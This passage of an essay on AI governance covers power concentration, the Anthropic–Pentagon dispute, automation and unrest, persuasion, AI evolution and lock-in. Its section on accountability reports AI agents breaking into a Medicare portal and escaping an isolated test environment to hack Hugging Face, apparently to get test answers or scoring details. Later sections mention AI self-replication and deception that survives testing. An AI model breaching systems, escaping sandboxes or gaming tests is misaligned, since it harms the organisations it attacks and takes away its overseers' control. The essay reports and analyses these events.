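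But the 11 per cent is not an estimate of the chance of a coup. The category was "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", so an expert worried only about inequality could have given it a high score. The bar for catastrophe also included a loss of $100 billion, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI is worth, which is far less serious than the end of democracy. And the study left "pragmatic" efforts mostly undefined, so each expert probably imagined different policies. The study is still decent evidence that concern about concentrated power extends well beyond Forethought.

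### Rules that strengthen the wrong people

For most of the 24 risks, the experts in the Delphi study gave the main responsibility to AI developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Responsibility for dangerous technologies usually falls to these groups, but that is awkward here because the people most able to seize power with AI run those same companies and governments.

Suppose the newsletter's figures are correct and a new law halves the risk from company leaders acting alone, from 8 to 4 per cent. The other routes carry a combined risk of about 15 per cent, so the law would do more harm than good if it raised that risk by more than four percentage points, a relative increase of about 27 per cent.

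A law regulating AGI could easily help a small group take control of a state. An agency that answers to the president and decides which models companies may release could punish the president's critics and reward his friends. Merging the leading companies into a national project would reduce the number of people who have to agree before someone misuses the technology. A law that slowed down companies in democracies could also help an autocracy overtake them, although a president with more power over AI might be better able to prevent this.

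The opposite fear is that a company becomes stronger than the state. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra imagines police and soldiers who depend on one company's AI for protection from everyone else's AI, and eventually from the company's own AI. If the AI is loyal to the company's chief executive, the government would be relying on something like foreign double agents. A reader, Linch, replied that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely, and that the executive branch would decide in detail what values the AI should have.

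The fear that a company will seize power and the fear that a government will do so could both be justified at different times. A government that notices a company pulling ahead in AI has good reason to take control of it. If it does, whoever runs the government gains the company's lead. A law that only transfers power from companies to the executive could therefore replace a smaller danger with a larger one. But a law can also restrict the executive, for example by limiting what the armed forces may do with AI, whoever supplies it.

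### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a company and a government fought openly over who should set such limits. The US Department of Defense, now calling itself the Department of War, had been using Anthropic's model Claude in connection with military operations since 2024, according to the court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this chronology from the appeals court's later opinion.

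Anthropic was willing to work with the military. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive boasted that it was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. But he said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the new terms, as Fortune (2026) reported. "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms," the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had written in a post quoted by Common Dreams. President Trump told federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department then ordered its removal within 180 days.

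The two prohibited uses are closely related to the danger of a coup. Fully autonomous weapons would replace the soldiers who might refuse an order, and mass surveillance would replace the many informers and clerks that a police state has needed. Nothing in the public record suggests that Hegseth wanted either for a coup, but the weapons would also obey his successors.

The government also has a serious case. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. A supplier that can forbid some lawful military uses might later forbid others, perhaps during a war. Thayer (2026), writing for a pro-Trump think tank in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that this leaves the armed forces uncertain what they can rely on. Anyone who shares Cotra's fear of companies with the power of states should take this argument seriously. Anthropic itself said that no private company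 should be involved in operational decisions, and it defended its two exceptions as limits on broad kinds of use.

Limiting AI to "any lawful use" is less strict than it sounds, because the executive decides much of what is lawful. A 2023 Pentagon directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" in autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon can rewrite its own directives. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator that it used commercially purchased phone location data, some of it from Americans, without warrants because it didn't think the law required them. AI could make such data far more revealing, and a court might take years to decide whether that changes what the law allows.

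The courts have split. Two courts heard the dispute because the government had issued two designations under different statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it for its criticism. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", as quoted by Outlook Business. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk and thought that balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job. In October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, and the case was still open in November.

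Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, one judge who later joined the majority called the technology "a fundamental black box", and another worried that it might not work as the government wanted. If those concerns are a reason to distrust Claude in the department's computer systems, they are also a reason not to let any company's model control weapons on its own.

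Even a complete victory in court wouldn't make Anthropic's limits binding on the government. According to MeriTalk, Lin said the department was "undisputedly free" to choose its supplier, so it can buy from a company that sets no such limits. A contract restrains the armed forces only while every good enough supplier insists on similar terms. That makes companies a weak safeguard, even when they are willing to lose business. The executive is also a poor choice to set the limits, since it would be restraining itself. Congress has so far left the matter to a contract negotiation, but it is better placed than either, because a statute could apply to every supplier and every future president, and voters can replace the people who wrote it.

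The dispute also gives some support to the idea that a government can stop a company. Hegseth went from an ultimatum to a formal designation in about a week, and Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic feared losing hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. But Anthropic kept building frontier models. Losing a customer is much less coercive than having soldiers arrive at the data centre, so the episode doesn't show what would happen if a company decided to resist.

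### Why it might never happen

A would-be ruler needs a large lead over everyone else, and nobody has one. Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for the past couple of years. Power is also still spread widely. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns even 1 per cent. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists "Not much" as the first possible result of AGI, in which progress hits bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up and governments cope.

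If AI speeds up AI research so much that a few months' lead turns into years of progress, the leading company could pull far ahead despite today's close race. Otherwise, the second-place company will have something nearly as good, and so will the government agencies that buy from it.

Armies are also slow to adopt new weapons. Major American weapons programmes often take more than a decade to deliver, and generals have reason not to want soldiers that someone else could hack or command. War can speed up adoption a great deal. Ukraine was making more than a million drones a year within three years of Russia's full-scale invasion, although human pilots still flew most of them. Legislators would probably have years to decide whom robot soldiers should obey during a long peace between the great powers, but they might have only a few months if a war began over Taiwan.

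A company would find it particularly hard to seize power by itself. Its data centres are enormous and depend on outside electricity, and the state can cut the power or arrest the directors. The company would have to build an armed force without any official, supplier or employee raising the alarm, while governments are watching AI companies more closely than ever.

AI might also help citizens defend themselves. The economist Lionel Page suggests in *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) that people could use AI to check whether politicians' claims fit the evidence and their earlier statements, which now takes time and expertise. He also describes a darker scenario that resembles Orwell's *1984*. Better-informed citizens can vote out a leader who is preparing to take over, provided they notice in time and the next election is fair.

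Most of these obstacles would do more to stop a company or a group of rebel officers than an elected head of state. A president already commands the army lawfully and doesn't have to hide a build-up of robots. He also may not need better AI than anyone else if the machines that guard the parliament and the courts follow his orders.

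## How AI could strain social order

Social order here means people's ability to rely on the law, on earning a living and on facts they share with their neighbours. A government with enough obedient robots could keep every street quiet without providing any of these. Someone in a police state may obey every rule and still not know whether officials will arrest him tomorrow, so he has less social order than a citizen of a democracy in the middle of a strike. This matters for regulation because a rule can make people more obedient while leaving them less able to rely on any of these things.

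AI could weaken social order by destroying jobs faster than people can find new ones, by breaking the law without anyone being held responsible, and by making it harder to tell what is true.

### Job loss and unrest

In August 1830, farm workers in Kent began a wave of riots that spread across 45 English counties. Over the next two years there were about 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine breaking and attacks on the authorities. Many of the targets were threshing machines, which separate grain from chaff. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income, and one worker with a horse-powered machine could do the work of five.

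Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They searched about 119,000 issues of regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned the machines, added machines listed in farm surveys, and compared the results with records of unrest in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of parishes with a known machine and 13.6 per cent of those without one.

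That comparison could be misleading. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, for instance. So Caprettini and Voth also looked at soil. Early machines could thresh only wheat at a profit, and wheat was harder to grow on Britain's heavy clay. Parishes that were all clay had about half as many machines as parishes with no clay, and about half as many riots. Before 1830, soil had made no clear difference to unrest. Unless wheat farming caused unrest in some other way, the machines probably caused it.

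The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The soil method implies that each extra machine led to at least six more riots. Caprettini and Voth recorded about 600 machines, which would mean the machines caused some 3,800 riots, more than there were. Their count probably missed most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes appear in the advertisements, so each recorded machine may stand for several real ones.

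Workers rioted less where they could find other work nearby. The link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town. This part of the evidence is a simple correlation, but it matters a lot for AI. If AGI could do nearly all mental work, an accountant who lost her job might find that related professions were cutting jobs too.

The riots of 1830 are a poor guide in other ways. Threshing machines hit a large part of the workforce in the same places and the same season, and created no skilled jobs for the people they replaced. AI has so far displaced relatively few workers, and most of those who lose their jobs in rich countries can claim benefits and vote. Farm labourers in 1830 couldn't vote, but they did have poor relief, an early welfare system under growing strain, so a safety net alone isn't enough to prevent riots. Voth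 told the American Economic Association that welfare systems become more important as technology destroys more jobs.

People who can vote may express their anger that way instead. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied elections in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated which occupations each person would probably have had in the labour market before the robots came, because a welder who had lost his job to a robot and now drove a van would look unaffected if judged by his current job. They then combined these estimates with how easily machines could do those occupations and how quickly the country was adopting robots.

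People who were more exposed on this measure were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers accounted for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional values and globalisation. In an earlier version of the research, Anelli and his co-authors also found that more exposed people were less satisfied with democracy and less confident that they could influence politics.

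Voting for a radical-right party is lawful, and a country where angry people vote instead of turning to violence has kept much of its social order. The results are evidence of lost confidence in institutions, which could lead to something worse, but they don't show that automation causes political violence. The researchers told PsyPost that automation is one of many causes of the political shift.

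AI might not provoke the same reaction. Industrial robots mostly replaced factory workers, while AI threatens many educated office workers, who tend to have different politics. Stanig suspects that anger about automation moved voters to the right partly because labour unions had declined. In later work on 15 countries, Anelli and his colleagues found that union membership fell in the regions most exposed to robots, mainly because jobs moved to industries with fewer union members. If Stanig is right, AI's political effect will depend a lot on which organisations can take up the grievances of people who lose their jobs.

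### When nobody answers for what an AI agent did

An AI agent carries out tasks with little supervision, for instance by searching the web and running programs. In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian government body, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents released to parliament.

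| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after reviewing old runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that the agency uses for tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that its portal had a security flaw |

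So 83 days passed before OpenAI told anyone in the government, and about four weeks of that came after its own staff had written up the incident. The news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor.

A month after the Medicare breach, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI in November. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the attack was foreseeable because the company tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight.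 OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

Criminal law is hard to apply here because most serious offences depend on what somebody intended or knew. If a person had broken into the Medicare portal, prosecutors could have asked what he was trying to do. Nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agent to break in, and a court can't imprison an agent. When reporters asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had technically broken no law, he didn't answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). People have less reason to rely on the law if a company can escape punishment for something they would be prosecuted for.

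Civil law is further along, because it can hold a company responsible for carelessness. California is suing OpenAI under a law against unfair business practices, and also argues that the company is a "public nuisance", meaning that its conduct endangers the public at large. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the total would be $200,000, which is very little for a company worth nearly $1 trillion. The court could count violations in other ways, though, and the other orders California wants could matter much more than the fines. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state is also asking a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits from them.

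Australia plans to fill the gap in its criminal law. A government review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies whose models cause harm that reasonable steps would have prevented. Prosecutors would no longer have to prove that anyone intended the harm. Similarly, British law already holds a company guilty if someone working for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The Australian government also wants a new regulator that can punish companies for failing to report security incidents quickly.

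Fast reporting may matter as much as the new offence, since people can't sue over an incident they don't know about. The testing organisation METR has urged AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The Hugging Face case shows why. According to the first reports, the agents were trying to steal the answers to a test. METR's investigation in August concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored. The motive makes little difference to Hugging Face, but it matters to anyone trying to train the next model to behave well.

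Blame was also easy to assign in these cases because one company, OpenAI, built the agents, ran them and chose their tasks. It would be harder to assign if a small business used another firm's software to run an open-weight model from a third country, and the model, given a vague instruction, broke into a hospital's computers. Each party could plausibly blame another. Courts have long divided blame for defective products and careless employees, so the problem may be manageable, but they will need reliable records of what the agent did and who told it to.

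### Persuasion and shared facts

Chatbots can change people's political opinions. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had Americans talk with a chatbot about the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of typical campaign advertisements in earlier elections. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

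*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to each person helped much less, which weakens the common fear of individually targeted propaganda. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

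A chatbot can also weaken people's false beliefs. *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that a short conversation with one reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory of their choice by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

In all these experiments, people had agreed to talk to a chatbot. A real propagandist has to get people's attention first, and that seems to be the hard part. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind one Russian and one Iranian influence campaign, as The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written comments on social media appeared to attract little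 interest. The Russian operators set up a fake research centre in Latin America, with local staff who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them.

In the campaigns OpenAI has reported, the parts that had some success relied on old tricks, such as fooling an editor. AI made the material cheaper to produce, but readers still ignored most of what strangers posted. However, OpenAI can only report the campaigns it catches. It has no accounts to ban when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, so the most competent campaigns may be missing from its reports.

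The companies that run popular chatbots already have their users' attention every day. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed almost immediately because the result was so clumsy. A slight bias in how a chatbot describes one candidate would be much harder to spot, and if most people used the same two or three chatbots, it could reach more voters than any foreign influence campaign.

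People may also stop believing things that are true. In experiments for *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), more than 15,000 Americans read or watched reports of real political scandals. When a politician dismissed a written report as misinformation, his supporters were more likely to stand by him than if he had apologised or kept quiet. This didn't work when the report was on video. But the experiments predate cheap, convincing fake video, so politicians may now be able to dismiss video in the same way.

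### What worried voters can and can't tell a regulator

Most Americans are uneasy about AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64 per cent of US adults held this view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that AI could one day threaten human survival. Wording can skew a single poll, but Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each.

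Ipsos surveyed 32 countries for its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* and found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. This regional divide could make it difficult to agree on rules that only work if most countries adopt them.

Polls like these show that politicians could probably pass strong rules without losing many votes, but they are much weaker evidence that the rules would do any good. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may be worried about her job, her electricity bill or human extinction, and a law that helps with one of these may do nothing for the others. Sharing the profits of AI, for example, wouldn't address concern about survival, which is mostly about alignment.

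A popular rule can make people worse off even when it does what it was meant to do. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close its nuclear power stations, and most Germans approved. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2019) estimates that coal and other fossil-fuel plants replaced much of the lost electricity, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The public's worry about nuclear accidents was sincere, but the government couldn't tell from it what would replace the reactors.

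### When order is the excuse

Liberals have long had reason to distrust anyone who wants new powers to protect social order, because governments have often used that aim as an excuse for censorship and surveillance. When labourers with a real grievance rioted in 1830, the British government ended the riots with soldiers and a special commission that passed 252 death sentences. In March 2022 Russia made it a crime, punishable by up to 15 years in prison, to spread "false information" about its armed forces, and used the law against people who told the truth about the war in Ukraine.

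Democracies also conduct mass surveillance. After the attacks of September 2001, the US National Security Agency secretly collected records of most Americans' phone calls. An independent federal board reviewed the programme in 2014 and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which it had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. A court had repeatedly approved the programme, but in secret and usually after hearing only from the government.

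AI strengthens the privacy objection to surveillance because it can read everyone's messages, which until recently no government could afford to pay people to do. A regulator that monitored chatbot conversations for dangerous uses of AI would also see people's medical worries, love affairs and opinions of the government.

In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny* (2012), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed considering an extreme form of protective surveillance, in which an AI somewhat more intelligent than people would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and control a very large number of robots. The AI would stop anyone from building more dangerous technology and help abolish disease and scarcity. Goertzel didn't claim that building it was definitely a good idea, but he thought it might be better than letting superintelligence arrive before anyone understood it.

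He did include safeguards against this: the AI Nanny would avoid doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand, and it would hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. But the AI itself would have to judge what people would oppose, and a majority might not object to the persecution of an unpopular minority. Probably nobody alive when it took over would live to see it give up power. Someone who thinks uncontrolled superintelligence will probably kill everyone might still accept the plan, but it is unlikely to appeal to anyone worried mainly about concentrated power.

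Much less drastic rules can meet most of the liberal objection if they have the right limits:

- **They apply to AI developers and their systems, not to what citizens say.** A regulator can require a company to report break-ins by its agents without reading anyone's conversations. It can also require a campaign to disclose that a machine wrote its messages without deciding whether the messages are true.
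- **Private records stay private.** The log of a personal AI agent is close to a diary of its owner's life, so officials should need a warrant from an independent court to see it.
- **The powers expire, and the public knows how officials use them.** Congress renewed the law behind the phone records programme several times while most Americans had no idea what it allowed. In 2015, two years after Edward Snowden leaked the details, the law came up for renewal again and Congress ended the bulk collection.

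A regulator that obeyed these limits would probably miss some people who were using an open-weight model at home to plan something terrible. How much surveillance this risk justifies depends on how much harm one person with such a model could do. A government that wants more power has a reason to exaggerate that harm.

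## How competition and early choices could shape the far future

Some people want governments to regulate AGI early mainly for the sake of people who won't be born for centuries. They fear that competition will slowly eliminate much of what people value, even though nobody wants it to. They also fear that whoever holds power at a critical moment will fix how society works so firmly that later generations can't change it. Strong central control is the obvious protection against runaway competition, but it could also make a bad arrangement permanent.

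### What spreads and what people value

Judging by their skeletons, many early farmers were shorter and sicker than the hunter-gatherers before them. Farming spread anyway because it fed more people on the same land, so farmers came to outnumber neighbours who may have had better lives. It worked out well in the end, but that took thousands of years and nobody planned it.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom asked whether a similar process could have a permanently bad outcome. He imagined digital minds that can copy themselves, so a successful type could multiply far faster than people do. He described two scenarios that might look like progress from outside. In one, these minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised software that does it better, until a hugely productive economy contains nobody who is conscious. In the other, they remain conscious but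 give up play, humour and art, because minds that spend time on such things fall behind minds that only work.

The first scenario could happen only if software can do everything a conscious mind does without being conscious, and nobody knows whether that's possible. The second requires only that leisure uses up time or resources, which it clearly does.

A single country could tax or ban the joyless way of life, but it would grow more slowly than countries that didn't. Bostrom concluded that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be worldwide coordination to change which ways of life succeed. He uses the word "singleton" for a world with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton doesn't have to be a dictatorship or even a government. *What is a Singleton?* includes the example of a moral code that enforces itself because its followers give each other preferential treatment.

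### Selection that nobody chooses

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the same reasoning to ordinary companies and their AI systems. It uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Things without DNA, such as web browsers, can meet these conditions. Internet Explorer died out because people stopped using it, and Microsoft built its replacement on the same technology as its rival, Google's Chrome.

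Suppose that organisations which leave their main decisions to AI make up 1 per cent of the economy, and that they grow 10 per cent faster per period than the rest. The ratio of their size to the rest starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each period. The two groups are the same size when 1.1^n = 99, so n = ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 periods.

| Periods | Share of organisations run by AI |
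|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 24 | 9% |
| 48 | 50% |
| 72 | 91% |
| 96 | 99% |

If each period lasts three months, the share reaches half in twelve years. But after six years it's still only 9 per cent, and a government looking at that figure might reasonably conclude that little is changing.

Hendrycks cites the Price equation, which describes this kind of change in general. When copies are exact, the average value of a trait changes each period by

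Δz = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is the trait, w is how much each individual multiplies, and w̄ is the average of w. In the example, with p as the AI-run share, this becomes 0.1·p·(1 − p) / (1 + 0.1·p). The share rises by a tenth of a percentage point in the first period and by 2.4 points when it is at half.

No one in this example chose the result. Each manager decided only how to run one company, and customers who would have preferred human managers may still have bought the cheaper product. The advantage might not last for 48 periods, because it could shrink once every competitor has good AI or vanish after a few expensive mistakes. The shift could also happen faster than the table shows, because companies can copy a successful rival without waiting for it to outgrow them.

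People could gradually lose influence even if organisations run by AI do exactly what their owners want. Hendrycks also claims that the AI systems that spread will tend to be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own kind at other people's expense, whether or not they intend to. An AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so it will usually make more money. An AI embedded in a company's daily operations is harder to switch off, so it will usually last longer. He adds that millions of AI generations could pass within one human lifetime.

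### Dogs, viruses and AI

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. People kept the obedient dogs and killed the ones that bit them, and the result was the opposite of selfish. The result depends on who controls reproduction. Blind selection favours whatever is good at surviving, while breeders get roughly the traits they select for. Those traits can include viciousness, as with fighting dogs, and an army could breed AI to kill, so Boudry and Friederich don't equate "domesticated" with "safe".

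Boudry and Friederich also give examples of competition making dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, and Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. But they give regulation and liability law some of the credit for safe flying, so the example is reassuring about competition under decent rules and much less so about competition without them.

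Both sides' arguments can be expressed with the same arithmetic. Suppose a hidden trait, such as a willingness to cut legal corners, makes an AI system spread 10 per cent faster, but each period there is some chance that its developer notices and withdraws it. If that chance is 20 per cent, the trait multiplies by 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 per period and dies out. If it is 5 per cent, the trait multiplies by about 1.05 and spreads. The break-even chance is about 9 per cent, so breeding works if developers can detect such traits often enough.

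In *Evolvable AI*, the biology and AI researchers Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises by itself. They worry that even breeding could go wrong, because AI developers select for intelligence, which could make AI harder to control, while farmers select for traits like milk yield, which have little to do with control. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they add that developers will have to judge complex AI by its behaviour, which makes it hard to rule out rare catastrophic failures.

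In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any human without becoming harder to control. That is true, but a chess program never has to reason about the people supervising it, whereas an AI that manages staff or negotiates contracts has to reason about people constantly. Boudry's reply that AI can be judged by its behaviour is stronger, because breeders knew nothing about genes for thousands of years and still mostly got the animals they wanted.

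Deception is a harder problem for Boudry's side. Boudry and Friederich say that an AI would have to be selfish before it had any reason to hide its selfishness, so selection can't explain where the selfishness came from. But a trait can stay hidden without anybody planning it. A moth that looks like bark survives because birds overlook it, and an unwanted trait in an AI could survive because testers miss it. Boudry accepts that blind evolution can produce this sort of deception. He expects this to take many generations of deceptive systems beating honest ones, and says that AI companies currently respond to deception by training it out.

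Both sides think AI that copies itself without human permission would be dangerous, and both would ban releasing it. Müller and his co-authors cite experiments in which AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited security flaws to do so. To evolve, the copies would also have to differ, pass on their differences and compete for many rounds. Boudry expects some AI to escape human control eventually, through an accident or malice, but he thinks the result would resemble the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and obedient AI could help hunt down escaped AI.

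A regulator would need a way to tell when a system was getting close to evolving by itself. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes an "evolvability risk assessment" that covers both the model and the whole system around it. A harmless model could become part of an evolving population if other software repeatedly copied it, changed the copies and kept the most successful ones.

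Selection could also act on people and AI together. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, imagines children receiving copies of their parents' AI systems. If those systems affected people's survival or how many children they had, evolution would start to shape each person and their AI as a pair. According to heise online's *Research*, the biologist Michael Hochberg calls such a merger "neither unusual nor necessarily threatening", although he acknowledges that similar evolutionary transitions often involved a loss of autonomy. That loss may not harm insects in a colony, but anyone who thinks people should keep a say in their own future would consider it serious, even if everyone ended up healthy and rich.

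### How AI could keep a regime in place

Dictators have always struggled to make their rule outlast them, because they eventually die and their successors have ideas of their own. Francisco Franco wanted his kind of rule to continue in Spain after his death, so in 1969 he chose Juan Carlos, a prince educated under his supervision, as his successor. Franco died in November 1975, and by the end of 1978 Spain had held free elections and adopted a democratic constitution, with the new king's support.

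*AGI and lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI could let a regime store its aims in detail and have AI systems pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The paper calls this lock-in. *What is lock-in?* attributes to Riedel the definition that lock-in occurs when a singleton run by AGI has values that don't change.

The regime would first have to preserve its aims. It could store a complete AI system that understands them, then restore it from backup whenever its judgment seemed to drift. A written constitution is not enough, because later officials can reinterpret it. Suppose the regime keeps 15 copies of the system, each with a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in a given year, and repairs them every year by majority vote. The vote gives the wrong answer only if at least eight copies are corrupted in the same year. If the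 copies become corrupted independently, that happens about once in 1.7 trillion years.

The regime would also need to enforce its aims. AI officials don't retire or die, so there would be no succession crisis, and copies of the same system have less reason to plot against each other than ambitious generals do. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, perhaps nobody else would be strong enough to overthrow it. The institution could arise from a seizure of power, but governments could also create it by treaty, with good intentions.

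The arithmetic depends heavily on the failures being independent. Fifteen identical copies share every flaw in the original, so one clever attack, or one unforeseen situation that they all misjudge, could corrupt all of them. A regime could reduce this risk by using several different designs, but these might interpret its aims differently. And if alignment is imperfect, the regime might preserve something its founders never wanted. Finnveden and his co-authors claim only that lock-in is technically feasible, not that it's likely.

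### Why early rules might last

Most political arrangements don't last long. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimated that half of all national constitutions are replaced within 19 years. Arrangements tend to last when the people who benefit from them can block change. In 1787 the small American states insisted on equal representation in the Senate, and under the Constitution no state can lose its equal representation without its consent. At the first census, Virginia had about 13 times as many people as Delaware. California now has about 67 times as many as Wyoming, and each still has two senators.

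*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends starting early on rules for areas that nobody has properly governed yet, including the rights of digital beings and property claims in space. The first rules in these areas may create groups who later defend those rules.

An AI-run industry in space could eventually dwarf everything on the ground, because Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the sun's light. It could build solar collectors in orbit and use their power to build more. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory in space. Governments agreed to it two years before anyone walked on the Moon, when there was little to fight over. By 1979, when a second treaty would have made the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, the possible profits were easier to imagine, and the United States, the Soviet Union and China did not join. Since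 2015, American law has let companies own what they mine in space, and they will defend that rule harder once they have working mines.

Digital minds raise a similar problem. Nobody knows whether AI systems are, or will be, capable of suffering. If the law treats them as property and they can in fact suffer, their owners will have a strong financial interest in keeping the law as it is. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, it paid the slaveholders £20 million, roughly 40 per cent of the government's annual spending. The opposite mistake could also be hard to undo. If the law gave votes to AI systems that can copy themselves, they could soon outvote everyone else and would probably vote to keep that right.

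If people can no longer acquire wealth through wages, whoever owns shares at that point may keep them simply because existing property law stays in force.

### When control becomes the danger

Incomplete attempts to stop evolution tend to fail. Antibiotics that kill most of the bacteria leave the resistant ones to multiply, and Müller and his two co-authors expect imperfect controls on AI to have the same effect. They therefore want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete", according to Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

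An authority that could find and stop every unauthorised copy of an AI would be close to the institution that Finnveden and his co-authors describe. It would need to monitor every powerful computer in the world and overrule anyone who resisted. It could use the same abilities to suppress a religion or a political movement. If the great powers of 1800 could have created such an authority, they would probably have told it to protect slavery and keep women from voting, and most of them would have thought this reasonable. An authority strong enough to end dangerous competition could also make its founders' moral mistakes permanent.

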